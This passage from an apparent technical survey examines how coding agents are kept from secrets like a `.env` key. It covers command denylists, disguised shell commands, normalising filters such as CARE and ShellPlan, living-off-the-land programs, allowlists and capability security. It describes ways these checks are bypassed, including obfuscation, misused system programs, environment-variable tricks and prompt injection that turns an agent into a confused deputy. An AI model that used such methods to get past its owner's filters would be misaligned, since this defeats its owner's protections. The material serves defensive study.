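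The fraction d also varies with the kind of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the stages an incident has to pass to enter a public database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and qualify as relevant. Sudden and dramatic harm is more likely to pass these stages.

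The 17% share for leaked secrets is probably too low, because a program can copy a login key without its owner noticing, whereas a wiped drive is hard to miss. In 8% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could judge the user's awareness, the affected user never found out, and security researchers reported the problem.

Comparisons between products have the same weakness. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Cursor for 37, but the difference may reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. Because 205 reports came from GitHub issues, a product whose users report problems there will look worse than one whose users write to a support desk.

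Such reports can still show how failures happen. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of responses to AI harms, found that sampling bias heavily affected the statistics of its incident database, but comparing similar incidents still yielded lessons. The 290 reports are likewise useful because they confirm that filters misjudge commands in ordinary use, including when nobody is attacking, which Chen and Lin's sandbox tests could not show.

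### The missing comparison with resource rules

Together, the two studies are strong evidence against relying on a denylist of commands as the main protection for a file. Most such lists are incomplete, completing them would often take dozens or hundreds of additions, and text filters have contributed to real damage. The evidence for rules about files is more indirect, because neither study measured whether such rules stop the accesses that command filters miss. Chen and Lin tested no resource rules. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that enforces rules on paths, and ran Claude Code with and without it on 112 routine tasks to compare how often the agent succeeded and how often it needed the user's permission. In another 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the files were safe because the file system held back all changes for review, regardless of its rules on paths. They did not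 replay the reported incidents.

Rashidi found the same omission in the wider literature. None of the survey's five papers on isolation or six on access control tested its defence against the gaps ShellSieve found. Rashidi suggests using those gaps as a ready-made test set. This would be a good way to catch mistakes in how a product enforces its rules, though a well-built sandbox should pass easily.

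Two papers offer some side-by-side evidence. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested the command checkers of eight coding agents and found that all of them approved some commands with forbidden effects. Codex's read-only sandbox, by contrast, allowed no lasting file changes in 83 cases, though the study did not cover the theft of secrets. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* compares protections against reading. Of fifteen ways for an agent to get at a protected file, the harness's permission rules covered three and its sandbox covered nine. Both covered two of the fifteen, and neither covered five. This favours the sandbox, but most of the classification comes from documentation and reasoning, and the author saw only two of the fifteen refused in practice.

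Chen and Lin collected lists of forbidden commands that people actually write and looked for what they forgot. Nobody has yet done the same for resource rules. Lists of protected files could also have a failure rate well above half, for a different reason, if most of them miss a backup or some other copy of a secret.

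## What does research on disguised commands show about matching text?

Chen and Lin counted the commands that were missing from people's lists. A command on the list can also get through if someone writes it in a way the filter doesn't recognise. Rewriting a command so that it looks different but does the same thing is called obfuscation. Security researchers were studying it in malware well before coding agents existed, and their results give a fair idea of how much a filter can catch from text alone.

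### One line, two readings

A text filter reads a command before the shell expands it. Suppose the variable `NAME` holds `Ana Silva`, and the agent writes `echo "Hello," $NAME`. The shell replaces the variable with its value, splits that value at the space, and removes the quotation marks. It then runs `echo` with the three arguments `Hello,`, `Ana` and `Silva`. A filter that searches the original line for `Ana` finds no match, even though nobody has disguised the command.

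An adversary can use these everyday shell features to hide the name of a program or a file. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes disguises that use escape characters, encodings, variables, wildcards and strings split into pieces. It lists more than 70 hacking groups, malicious programs and campaigns that have used them. One recent addition is a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker had Claude Code use encoded PowerShell scripts. The breach shows that agents use disguised commands in real attacks, but it isn't an example of someone getting past an owner's filter, because the agent was the attacker's own tool.

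Ways around the filters are common too. Li counted 171 security advisories, published between July 2025 and October 2026, about bypassing an agent's approval of shell commands. Ten mainstream agents account for 58 of them, and OpenClaw, another open-source agent, accounts for the other 113. Disguise explains only some of the failures. Of the 17 root causes Li found in tests of eight agents, seven were differences between how the checker and the shell divided up a line. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey of eleven open-source agents, found that ten left the route to the shell exposed, and some of those had no text filter. The eleventh, Continue, interprets commands before matching them.

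### Looking for the disguise instead of the command

Much of the older research concerns PowerShell, the shell and scripting language that comes with Windows. Bohannon and Holmes began *Revoke-Obfuscation* (2017) with a common malicious line that downloads code and runs it, which can be written in far too many ways to cover with fixed patterns. But heavily disguised code looks nothing like normal code, so they tried to detect the disguise and leave the code's purpose to a later investigation.

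The researchers' first method compared how often each character appears in a script with the average for ordinary scripts. Of the scripts it flagged, 89% were disguised, but it found only 37% of all the disguised scripts. An attacker could also defeat it by padding a script with harmless text until the frequencies looked normal.

The second method needed much more data. Bohannon and Holmes downloaded about 408,000 PowerShell scripts, reviewed about 7,000 of them by hand, and added 383 entries from a contest for deceptive code. They ran existing scripts through three automatic disguising tools to produce another 4,188 examples. This gave them 5,674 scripts labelled as clean and 5,590 labelled as disguised. For each script, their program calculated 4,098 features, such as the mix of operators and the length of command names. They used 80% of the scripts to train the program, which gave each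 feature a weight, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose to 96%, and the program missed about a tenth as many disguised scripts as the character count had.

The same three tools supplied scripts for both training and testing, so the 96% applies mainly to disguises that those tools produce. A classifier of this kind also doesn't measure whether a script is harmful, so it misses attacks written in plain PowerShell and may flag unusual but harmless scripts.

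Later work also tried to detect disguise, but with different methods. Outrata, Polak and Kopp (2024), in *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models*, trained a small language model to spot disguised command lines in logs, because catching even a single pattern with signatures would take an exhaustive list. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security framework for agents, checks for signs such as excessive escape characters and scattered empty quotation marks, and asks the user to approve any command with a medium or high level of disguise. This takes little computation, but it also counts a command nested inside another as a sign of disguise, and nested commands are normal in shell scripts. More prompts about normal commands would probably make users even quicker to approve what they are asked about.

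### Undoing the disguise

A filter could instead try to recover the original command. The first tools for PowerShell used text patterns to find known disguises, and later ones used the script's grammatical structure. They had trouble with scripts that compute their contents step by step, for instance with a loop that changes every character of a hidden address. The address doesn't appear in the text, and a tool that simulates only parts of the script easily loses track of the variables.

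Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PowerPeeler*, uncovered disguised commands by running the script. Their modified version of PowerShell records the value of each expression as the script computes it, then replaces the disguised pieces of the text with those values. They tested it on 4,264 varied script files and 381 command lines drawn from 1.7 million malicious samples. PowerPeeler recovered the disguised pieces correctly 95% of the time, compared with 46% for the next best tool.

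That gap is good evidence that run-time values matter, at least for malware whose authors try hard to hide it. But a filter that has to decide before a command takes effect can't use this method directly, because the method recovers the text by running the script. Malware analysts avoid the problem by working on isolated machines. An agent's harness could also run commands in isolation, as Tether does with its disposable file layer, but it could then monitor which files each command opens and would have less need to recover the text.

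To counter disguised commands, MITRE ATT&CK recommends a Windows feature that lets PowerShell pass each block of code to antivirus software just before running it, after removing the outer layers of disguise. Bohannon and Holmes found that this counters most of the techniques they describe. It still leaves gaps. According to Li and colleagues, strings that the code joins only as it runs are still in pieces when the antivirus software receives them.

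### Matching after the shell has finished

Research on company networks suggests that a filter's rules would miss a lot even if the filter could undo everything the shell does. Many companies record every program that starts on their computers and compare the records with rules written by experts. By the time the operating system creates a record, the shell has resolved most disguises, because the operating system needs the program's name in plain text to start it.

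In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2024) examined 292 such rules for Windows from Sigma, a popular public collection. For each rule, they tried to carry out the malicious action it describes and checked that the rule detected it. Then they looked for another command line that did exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any other. They succeeded completely for 110 rules and partly for 19, together 44% of the total. They suspected that another 51 could be evaded but couldn't confirm it, and 12 rules were faulty and didn't detect what they were meant to.

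Uetz and colleagues sort the evasions into five kinds: inserting characters that the program ignores, using a synonym for an option, leaving out unnecessary characters, changing the order of arguments, and writing a value in another notation. Most of these depend on the program that receives the arguments. Many programs accept both a long and a short name for the same option, for example, and a filter can treat the two as equivalent only if someone has listed them as equivalent for that program.

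Some of the result may be specific to Windows, where a program receives its command line as a single string and interprets quotation marks itself. On Linux, the shell removes them before the program starts, so some of the inserted characters would make no difference. But synonyms and reordered arguments would work just as well there.

Uetz and colleagues think it is practically impossible to fix the rules by adding every variation. They built Amides, a system that learns from the existing rules and from normal activity, and raises an alert when an event looks more like something a rule describes than like normal activity. Using four weeks of records from a network with more than 50,000 users, it caught 70% of 512 evasions that they had written by hand, with no false alerts. This is a big improvement for a security team that would otherwise have seen none of them, but it is less reassuring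 for a filter meant to keep a key secret, because three in ten still get through.

### Normalising first

The strongest form of text matching combines several of these ideas. The filter first normalises a command (reduces it to a standard form), then applies its rules. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed three-stage system of this kind for agents.

1. Canonicalization produces the standard form. CARE strips away shells and other programs wrapped around a command, resolves quotation marks and escape characters, decodes common encodings, and puts the values of simple variables back in place. It does this in a single pass and never runs any part of the command. It also keeps the original text, so later checks can use both versions.
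2. Attribution gives the command four risk scores between 0 and 1. One is for its structure, such as output piped straight into an interpreter. Another comes from a list of about 250 program names, sorted into classes from read-only to destructive. A third depends on which paths the command mentions and whether it reads or writes them. The last comes from 139 patterns for known attacks.
3. Resolution makes the decision. Low scores mean allow, high scores mean deny, and for those in between, CARE applies a few fixed rules and then asks a language model about any case that remains.

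CARE combines the scores with fixed weights:

score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

The filter allows commands that score below 0.15 and denies those that score 0.35 or above. Suppose an agent uses `cat` on a file of cloud login keys. The program scores 0 because `cat` only reads, but the path scores 0.85 because the file holds secrets. If no pattern matches, the total is 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255, which is in the middle range. A fixed rule denies any command in that range that touches a secret file, without the model having to judge it.

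The path scores apply a rule about a resource to text. They contribute a good deal to CARE's performance on the main test, which has 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. With all its parts, CARE caught 76% of the dangerous commands. Without the path scores, the version that doesn't use a language model caught only 53%. Removing the program list lowered the figure the most, to 42%.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a similar filter that rewrites commands in nine ways. It checks the original command and every rewritten version, then acts on the most severe result. This protects against a rewriting step that accidentally turns a dangerous command into a harmless one.

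### How well normalisation works

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 50 dangerous commands, each disguised in five ways. The table shows how many CARE caught, compared with a simple filter of 22 text patterns and a language model that judged every command. The last row shows how often each blocked harmless commands from a separate set of the same size.

| Kind of disguise | Text patterns | Language model | CARE |
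|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spaces and separators | 54% | 94% | 90% |
| Text split across variables | 48% | 98% | 90% |
| Commands nested in commands | 46% | 100% | 92% |
| Escapes and encodings | 24% | 100% | 84% |
| Wrapped in another program | 24% | 100% | 98% |
| All 250 disguised commands | 39.2% | 98.4% | 90.8% |
| Harmless commands blocked | 0.4% | 25.2% | 11.6% |

CARE does far better than the simple patterns, but it isn't clear how much of this comes from normalisation. CARE also has more rules and several other checks, and Liu and colleagues didn't test it with the first stage switched off. Some commands may score highly just because they are disguised. In one of the paper's examples, a nested shell alone raises the score to 0.18, above the threshold for allowing a command, although the other checks found nothing. This may help explain why CARE caught 91% of the disguised commands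 but only 76% of the dangerous commands in the main test.

The language model caught nearly every disguised command, but it also blocked a quarter of the harmless ones. Some of the harmless commands, such as those deleting temporary files, looked dangerous out of context, so they were a harder test than normal work would be. On 300 everyday tasks, CARE blocked one command, while the same language model on its own blocked 44.

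Yang reports a similar success rate of about 93% on disguised commands. However, Yang had already changed AgentTrust's rules in response to the test cases, and so doesn't present this as a result on unseen commands. It shows only that people can write rules for disguises they already know. Neither study let an adversary examine the filter and keep trying. If one wording in ten gets through, an adversary who can test wordings in advance will soon find one that does, much as Uetz and colleagues did with Sigma's published rules.

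For an agent that isn't under attack, false alarms may matter more. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of commands are dangerous, then out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24, and wrongly block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of the commands it blocked would be harmless.

Adding a language model to judge doubtful cases made CARE better in one test and worse in another. In the main test, the model reviewed 23 commands and correctly released three harmless file transfers. In the other test, a separate copy of the same model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks. Without a filter, 75% of these commands ran successfully in a sandbox. CARE reduced this to 37% without its language model and to 52.5% with it, because the model released commands that the fixed checks had flagged. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the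 same model both wrote and judged the commands.

### What rewriting can't recover

Normalisation works on disguises that can be undone from the text alone: quotation marks, escapes, extra spaces, known wrappers, common encodings, and variables whose values appear in the same line. It has to follow the shell's rules exactly, which is difficult. When Liu and colleagues tried 65 dangerous commands, CARE's parser for Bash, the usual shell on Linux, failed on 11%. CARE denies a command it can't parse only if a word it considers high-risk is still visible.

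An agent can also use a different program with the same effect, in which case there may be no disguise to remove. Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 69 entries from a public catalogue of legitimate programs that attackers can misuse, choosing programs they hadn't used to write its rules. They report only a combined score and a false-alarm rate, which together imply that CARE caught 41 of the 69, or 59%. The language model on its own caught 61, but it wrongly blocked 16 of 69 harmless commands, compared with nine for CARE.

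Normalising a line such as `python3 setup.py` also doesn't reveal the code inside the script. CARE checks each command separately, so it can't connect a command that downloads a script with a later one that runs it. AgentTrust keeps a session history and checks it for seven known sequences of this sort, but this list, too, includes only what someone has thought of.

Some values, such as a server's reply, don't exist until the command runs, so a filter can't determine them from the command's text. A better parser wouldn't help, for the reasons behind Rice's theorem. The filter can still treat any command that depends on such values as suspicious, which is roughly what Continue does with variables.

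Li proposes avoiding the shell altogether instead of trying to predict what it will do. Li's program, ShellPlan, accepts only a small, strict part of the shell's language. It translates each line once into a list of programs and arguments, checks that list, and starts the programs directly. Because the shell doesn't interpret the line again, the programs and arguments that run are the ones ShellPlan checked. ShellPlan let through none of 4,174 attack commands. In a test with ten models, attacks succeeded in none of 90 runs, compared with 62 of 90 without protection.

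ShellPlan refers anything outside its small language to the user, which can leave harmless tasks unfinished. The ten models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with it and 93 without it. Smaller models accounted for most of the difference, while six leading models completed all 36 of their standard programming tasks. For an owner whose agent runs on a strong model, removing the mismatch seems worth this limitation. But Li's study left out the theft of secrets, so it doesn't show whether ShellPlan would protect the key in `.env`.

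ShellPlan also needs a description of what each permitted program can do with its arguments, because arguments can make an ordinary utility write to a file or start another program. Li's tests of existing agents included 55 commands that did this. Each of the eight checkers, including Continue's, approved at least nine of them, and one approved 47.

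## What do misused system programs show about listing dangerous programs?

An attacker who uses an ordinary program already on the computer doesn't need to disguise it. Such a program, known as a living-off-the-land binary (LOLBin), is genuine, its name appears in plain text, and people often need it for their work. Defenders of company networks have been listing these programs for years, and their experience gives an agent's owner some idea of how well such a list would restrain the agent.

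### The term and the two catalogues

Keshet, in *What Are LOLBins and How Do Attackers Use Them in Fileless Attacks?*, credits the malware researchers Christopher Campbell and Matt Graeber with the phrase "living off the land", meaning attacks that spread malware with trusted tools that come with the system. The practice is older than the phrase, and according to a white paper from Broadcom, which owns the security company Symantec, attackers have used it for decades, especially on Unix. They don't have to bring their own programs, and their activity looks much like an administrator's daily work.

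Specialists don't agree on which programs count as misused system programs. *Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, 2021) includes any program with a recognised legitimate use that someone uses in an attack, either to do the harm directly or as a step towards it. This definition depends on how a program is used, so even `cat` qualifies if an attacker gets an agent to print `.env` with it. A complete list would therefore have to include nearly every program on the machine.

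The public catalogues are narrower. LOLBAS covers Windows, and its project description, *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)*, states the aim of documenting every program, script and library that attackers can use in this way. Each entry must be a file signed by Microsoft, although an early version also accepted software from other reputable vendors and open-source projects. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, reports at least 347 Windows programs in the catalogue.

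GTFOBins does the same for Unix-like systems, including Linux. It lists programs that can help someone get around local restrictions on misconfigured systems. The page of *gtfo*, a search tool on GitHub, credits the developers norbemi and cyrus_and with creating GTFOBins, and GitPedia's *GTFOBins.github.io* dates its first publication to 2018. The catalogue sorts its entries by function. StefanBatory's summary, *GTFOBins*, mentions reading files, opening a shell, uploading, downloading and running commands. LOLBAS uses a similar scheme.

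An owner could forbid every program in the catalogue that has the label for reading files. That list would probably be much better than the typical one in Chen and Lin's sample. But it would also block many programs that the agent needs, and the owner would have to keep checking the catalogue for new programs with that label.

### How often malware uses these programs

Barr-Smith and colleagues made the first large measurement. They collected 31.8 million Windows programs in nine datasets and obtained reports for about 16 million of them, showing what each did when the malware-scanning service VirusTotal ran it in a sandbox. They counted a sample as living off the land if its report showed it using at least one such system program, excluding cases where the sandbox itself had started the system program.

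| Programs tested | Share that used a system program this way |
|---|---|
| Harmless software | 2.05% |
| Ordinary malware, average | 9.41% |
| Ordinary malware, range across datasets | 5.42% to 12.72% |
| Malware from advanced attack groups, many of them state-backed | 26.26% |

So the practice is common, particularly among capable attackers, but most malware samples in the study didn't do it. A few malware families relied on it in nearly every sample, while many others hardly used it. The figures are several years old (one collection dates from December 2019), so they can't show how common the practice is today.

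The 2.05% of harmless programs that start one of these tools matters most for a filter. Suppose a company blocks every new program that does so, and 1% of new programs are malware. Out of 10,000 programs, it would block about 9 malicious ones and 203 harmless ones, and miss the other 91 malicious ones. False alarms could be higher, because Barr-Smith and colleagues excluded a common Windows installer tool from the count for harmless software. They considered its use there legitimate, but a filter that matches program names would still block it.

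They also tested ten popular antivirus products by using each of six system programs to start code that gave them remote control of the machine. The products stopped 4 of the 60 attempts. The researchers reported their results to the vendors and repeated the test nine months later, when the products stopped 25. They then changed the code but gave the system programs the same arguments, and 19 of those 25 attempts succeeded. Most of the improvement had therefore come from recognising particular code rather than the misuse of the system programs.

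Some vendors replied that rules against the misuse would cause too many false alarms. The data support this, since both malware and harmless software most often used trusted programs to start other code. But malware was more likely to gather information about the system, change the registry (the database of Windows settings) or arrange to start again later, so what a program does with these tools can help a detector identify malware.

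Detectors that learn from the text of commands have had mixed results. *SENTINEL* reports that an earlier detector, LOLWTC, reached almost 94% accuracy on its validation data but only 52% on commands from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group. The paper attributes the drop to encoding that destroyed the features LOLWTC relied on, so the result partly reflects how LOLWTC handles disguised commands. The comparison also comes from a paper presenting a rival system. Even so, a drop that large is a good reason not to trust a score obtained only on familiar examples.

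### Why normalisation doesn't help here

A living-off-the-land command may already be in the standard form that normalisation produces. If N is the normalisation step and x is such a command, then

N(x) = x

and a rule gives the same answer with normalisation as without it. The owner can forbid x or permit it, but a perfect parser won't provide any more information about what the user of the command wants.

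To allow a command for one purpose and block it for another, a filter needs information beyond the command's text, such as who started the program, which files it opens or where it sends data. An administrator and an intruder can run the same tool with the same arguments, and so can an agent doing its task and one following instructions from a malicious web page. This may help explain why CARE did much worse on catalogued programs than on disguised commands.

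### What the official guidance recommends

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine other agencies from five countries published *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024) after seeing Chinese and Russian state-backed groups misuse system programs to stay inside critical infrastructure. CISA's own red teams, which attack organisations with their permission to test their defences, often use publicly known versions of these techniques, and defenders rarely notice.

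The guidance points readers to LOLBAS and GTFOBins but doesn't tell them to block everything in the catalogues. It recommends these measures, among others:

- Keep detailed logs in a place where an intruder can't alter them.
- Record how people and programs normally behave, and investigate departures from that.
- Choose a small set of administrative tools, and block or raise an alert on all others.
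- Let only approved applications run, and monitor the common LOLBins among them.
- Divide the network so that an intruder on one machine can't easily reach the rest.

CISA warns that a valid digital signature can mislead defenders into thinking a tool is safe for everyone. A signature confirms who published a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the person running it intends. The agencies also advise against blanket permission for common tools. Their red teams often find overly broad exceptions for one remote-administration tool, granted because administrators use it regularly. Agent owners face similar pressure, since they most want to permit the commands that cause the most approval prompts.

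Some of this advice would be hard to apply to a coding agent. A record of normal behaviour is most useful when a tool always runs with the same options or under the same account, as in one of CISA's examples. An agent runs under its owner's account and constantly writes new command lines, so an unusual command is only a weak sign of misuse. Logging and network limits would be easier to apply. The agencies say there is "no foolproof solution" and recommend using the measures together.

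### Why Microsoft's block rules keep growing

Windows' App Control feature, formerly Windows Defender Application Control, is an alternative to a denylist. An organisation specifies which programs may run, and the feature blocks the rest. But Microsoft also publishes a list of legitimate applications that can bypass such a policy, such as PowerShell, a build tool and a script host, and recommends blocking them unless the business absolutely needs them.

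When the list was fairly new, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) told administrators to test the rules and apply them to programs they weren't using. According to Microsoft's guide to the Essential Eight, an Australian government security standard, organisations at all three levels must control which applications run on their workstations, and those at the upper two must also adopt the block rules. The denylist therefore supplements the allowlist, and organisations need it because the allowlist lets in programs that can run other programs' code.

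The list of misused system programs grows as people find more of them. Members of the security community continuously send Microsoft reports, according to a May 2019 copy of *Microsoft recommended block rules*. Three years later, the version in BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) has a name among its first four alphabetical entries that the 2019 copy lacks. In one research project, the security company Pentera (2023) found 12 more Windows programs that it considered candidates for LOLBAS.

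An update can take a program off the list if the problem was a mistake. Microsoft recommends blocking old versions of one system-information tool but has fixed the latest version. It can't do the same for a script host, because a script host is meant to run scripts. New software also keeps appearing, and a single feature that runs code from a file may be enough to put a program on the list. A block list can only include programs that somebody has already found to be useful to attackers.

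### Listing permitted programs instead

One alternative is for owners to list the few programs their agent needs, instead of the dangerous ones, and refuse all others by default. CISA recommends this approach partly because it leaves defenders with fewer tools to monitor. CISA says that a typical business user will never open a command prompt, so the list for an office computer can leave out shells and scripting tools altogether.

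This reply is weak against living-off-the-land programs. Oesch, Hutchins and Koch (2025) note in *Living Off the LLM* that such tools are typically on the allowlist already and leave no malware signature. They expect attackers to use language models installed on people's computers in the same way. A coding agent makes the problem worse because its job is to write and run programs.

Let E(p) be everything the agent can bring about by running program p, given the permissions of the account it uses. If the owner permits programs p₁ to pₙ, the agent can bring about

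E(p₁) ∪ E(p₂) ∪ … ∪ E(pₙ)

If the allowed programs include a general-purpose interpreter, such as Python, the agent can use it to do almost anything the account may do. Removing `cat` or a file-copying program from the list then makes some tasks less convenient but hardly changes what the agent can reach. The list's length is a poor measure of its strictness, because one entry can undo the effect of leaving out hundreds of others.

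An interpreter is the obvious case, but most development tools depend on instructions that aren't in the command.

| Permitted program | What determines its effect | Who may be able to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | The script it runs | The agent |
| Build tool or test runner | Build instructions and the project's code | The agent |
| Package manager | The project's list of packages and any scripts in them | The agent, or a package's author |
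| Version control program | Settings, and scripts that it starts at set moments | Anyone who can write to those files |

Version control programs, which record successive versions of a project's files, often start other programs, for instance to let the user edit a message or to check a change before recording it. Joshua Rogers maintains GTFOArgs, a catalogue of legitimate arguments that can make Unix programs run other code or operate on files. Its 26 entries include compilers, build tools, version control programs and archive tools. An owner who allowed none of these programs would have trouble using the agent for programming.

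A narrower allowlist could permit only exact commands, such as the one that runs the project's tests. This helps against slips and prevents the agent from adding a dangerous argument. However, the test command runs the project's code, which the agent can usually edit. The owner could stop the agent from changing the tests and build files, but that would be a rule about files rather than commands, and the agent may need to change those files for its task.

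Settings outside the project can also change what an approved command does, even if its text and the program stay the same. When a program starts, it may read configuration files in the user's home directory and environment variables, which are named values it inherits from the shell. These can determine where it looks for code or which helper program it starts. *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a flaw of this kind in Cursor. Before version 2.3, Cursor's allowlist mode let certain unlisted shell commands run without approval, and an attacker could use them to change environment variables that influence trusted commands. According to Docker, which sells sandboxes as an alternative, Cursor's documentation now describes the allowlist as best-effort.

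That flaw has been fixed, so it doesn't prove that every allowlist is easy to bypass. The wider problem remains even if the harness matches every command correctly, because some permitted programs are designed to take instructions from elsewhere.

Claude Code's auto mode deals with this problem much as Microsoft does, by adding a denylist to the allowlist. In their experiments, Chen and Lin identified 19 entries on this denylist: ten interpreters, six package-manager commands that run code, and three local or remote shells. The judging model has to review these even if the user's allowlist includes them. This is a sensible precaution, but the denylist omits other standard programs that can run arbitrary code. An owner who switches from a denylist to an allowlist may therefore still depend on a denylist, now of programs too powerful to allow without review.

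An allowlist can still work well for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that only searches documents may need a handful of simple programs and no way to run new code. The owner would have to check each program's options, which is feasible for five programs but not for a whole development environment. For a general coding agent, an allowlist is better for deciding which commands need an approval prompt than for protecting a secret.

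If the operating system denies the agent's processes access to `.env`, the owner can permit Python without deciding whether it is dangerous. But rules about files wouldn't cover everything malware does with system programs. Barr-Smith and colleagues sorted these uses into nine purposes. Several involve objects a rule could name, such as registry settings, firewall settings and file permissions. But malware also uses system programs to stop other programs, often security software. To prevent that, an owner has to restrict access to running processes as well as to files, hosts and secrets.

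## What does capability-based security add to rules about resources?

An operating system can deny an agent's processes access to `.env`, but the agent can still get a key stored there if a program with wider permissions reads the file for it. Capability-based security tries to prevent this by changing how programs refer to files. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. A program without a capability for a file can't open it, and has no capability to pass to another program that could open the file on its behalf.

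*Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT described a system for running many people's programs on one machine. Their design gives each computation a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, for instance read but not write. A program refers to a segment by its position in the list, so it can't refer to one that isn't listed.

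### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) tells it in *The Confused Deputy* as a "nearly true story" with some details changed.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
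2. Staff added code to the compiler that recorded which language features people used. It wrote these statistics to a file named STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To let the compiler write to STAT, staff gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
4. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
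5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had no permission to write to BILL directly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the same situation for agents. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a subject and an object, an agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

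(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

In Hardy's story, the compiler is in the agent's place and BILL is the target.

The story shows that a rule about files can fail even when the operating system checks the access as it happens and applies the rule correctly. The rule depended on which program requested access, and the compiler had no way to indicate whether it was using its own permission or its caller's.

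Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. An owner who lists forbidden commands must also keep updating the list. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. This would have protected BILL, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection.

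In a capability system, the compiler has a capability for STAT, and the caller passes it another for the debugging file. A caller who can't write to BILL can't pass a capability for it, because they don't have one. The compiler doesn't have to check any file names, and its programmer doesn't have to know that BILL exists.

### Names, lists and references

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term "ambient authority" for permission that a program exercises without selecting it. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks for a file by name without presenting credentials, and the account it runs under determines whether the request succeeds. A program that can't tell its permissions apart can't limit each one to its intended purpose, which was the compiler's problem.

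Miller and colleagues wrote partly to correct the belief that capabilities are just another way to store an access list, which records who may use a file. The belief comes from a table like this one, which shows what an owner might want for a project:

| | `.env` | `main.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Read, write | Read, write |
| Agent | None | Read, write |
| Backup program | Read | Read |

An access list stores a column of the permissions table with each file, while a capability system stores a row with each program. Both hold the same permissions, but with access lists a program needs a separate way to name the file, such as a path, which anyone can write down. A capability is both the reference to the file and the permission to use it.

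Access lists also need names for the programs. Running programs come and go too quickly for anyone to keep such lists up to date, so in practice the lists name user accounts. An agent that runs under its owner's account therefore has the owner's permissions, and the system doesn't make the distinction shown in the table above.

The owner can protect `.env` in three ways, from weakest to strongest:

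- **A rule that forbids the file.** The agent can ask for any file, and the system refuses this one. A forgotten copy of the key is still readable.
- **A list of who may use the file.** The system refuses everyone else, including programs that nobody thought of. But a program on the list can be a confused deputy, and the list doesn't restrict an agent that uses a listed account.
- **No reference to the file.** The agent receives capabilities for the files it needs and none for `.env`. It has nothing to phrase a request for, and no reference to pass to a deputy.

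Withholding references is a way to give a program only the permissions its task requires, which is the principle of least privilege. Miller and colleagues argue that access lists for whole accounts can't do this, because two programs under the same account may need very different permissions.

### The agent as a deputy

A coding agent with a shell is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes it as serving two masters, the person who installed it and whatever outside content or tool description it last retrieved. If the owner has turned off approvals, a single session may be able to read secrets, run shells and open network connections, all under one identity. Hidden instructions in a web page can then make the agent misuse that access, just as the Tymshare user made the compiler misuse its own by typing BILL.

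The term covers two situations that need different remedies. In one example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the salary database, but the agent does. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would limit the agent to what everyone in the chain of delegation may do. If A₁ to Aₙ are their permissions, the agent may use only

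A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

This stops the salary request. It does little against a malicious web page, because the chain contains only the owner and the agent, and both are allowed to read `.env`. If the page counted as a member with no permissions, the agent couldn't do anything after reading it.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found a related fault in three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks by default whether the agent may use a tool with particular values. In a test with LangChain and a simulated payment system, a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account went through. Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list of allowed accounts.

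Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating", but a tool that changes the payout account isn't a capability in Hardy's sense. The tool carries the authority to make the change, while the model supplies the name of the new account separately, as text. A tool that could pay only one fixed account would be much closer to one.

Capabilities don't guarantee that a deputy will use them properly. Miller and colleagues compare them to keys, and note that someone who tries every key on the ring at any door can still be misled. A language model does much the same when it holds a capability for `.env` and picks whichever capability suits the text it has just read. The owner can withhold the capability, or make the agent choose its actions before it reads anything untrusted.

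### Capsicum: removing file names from a process

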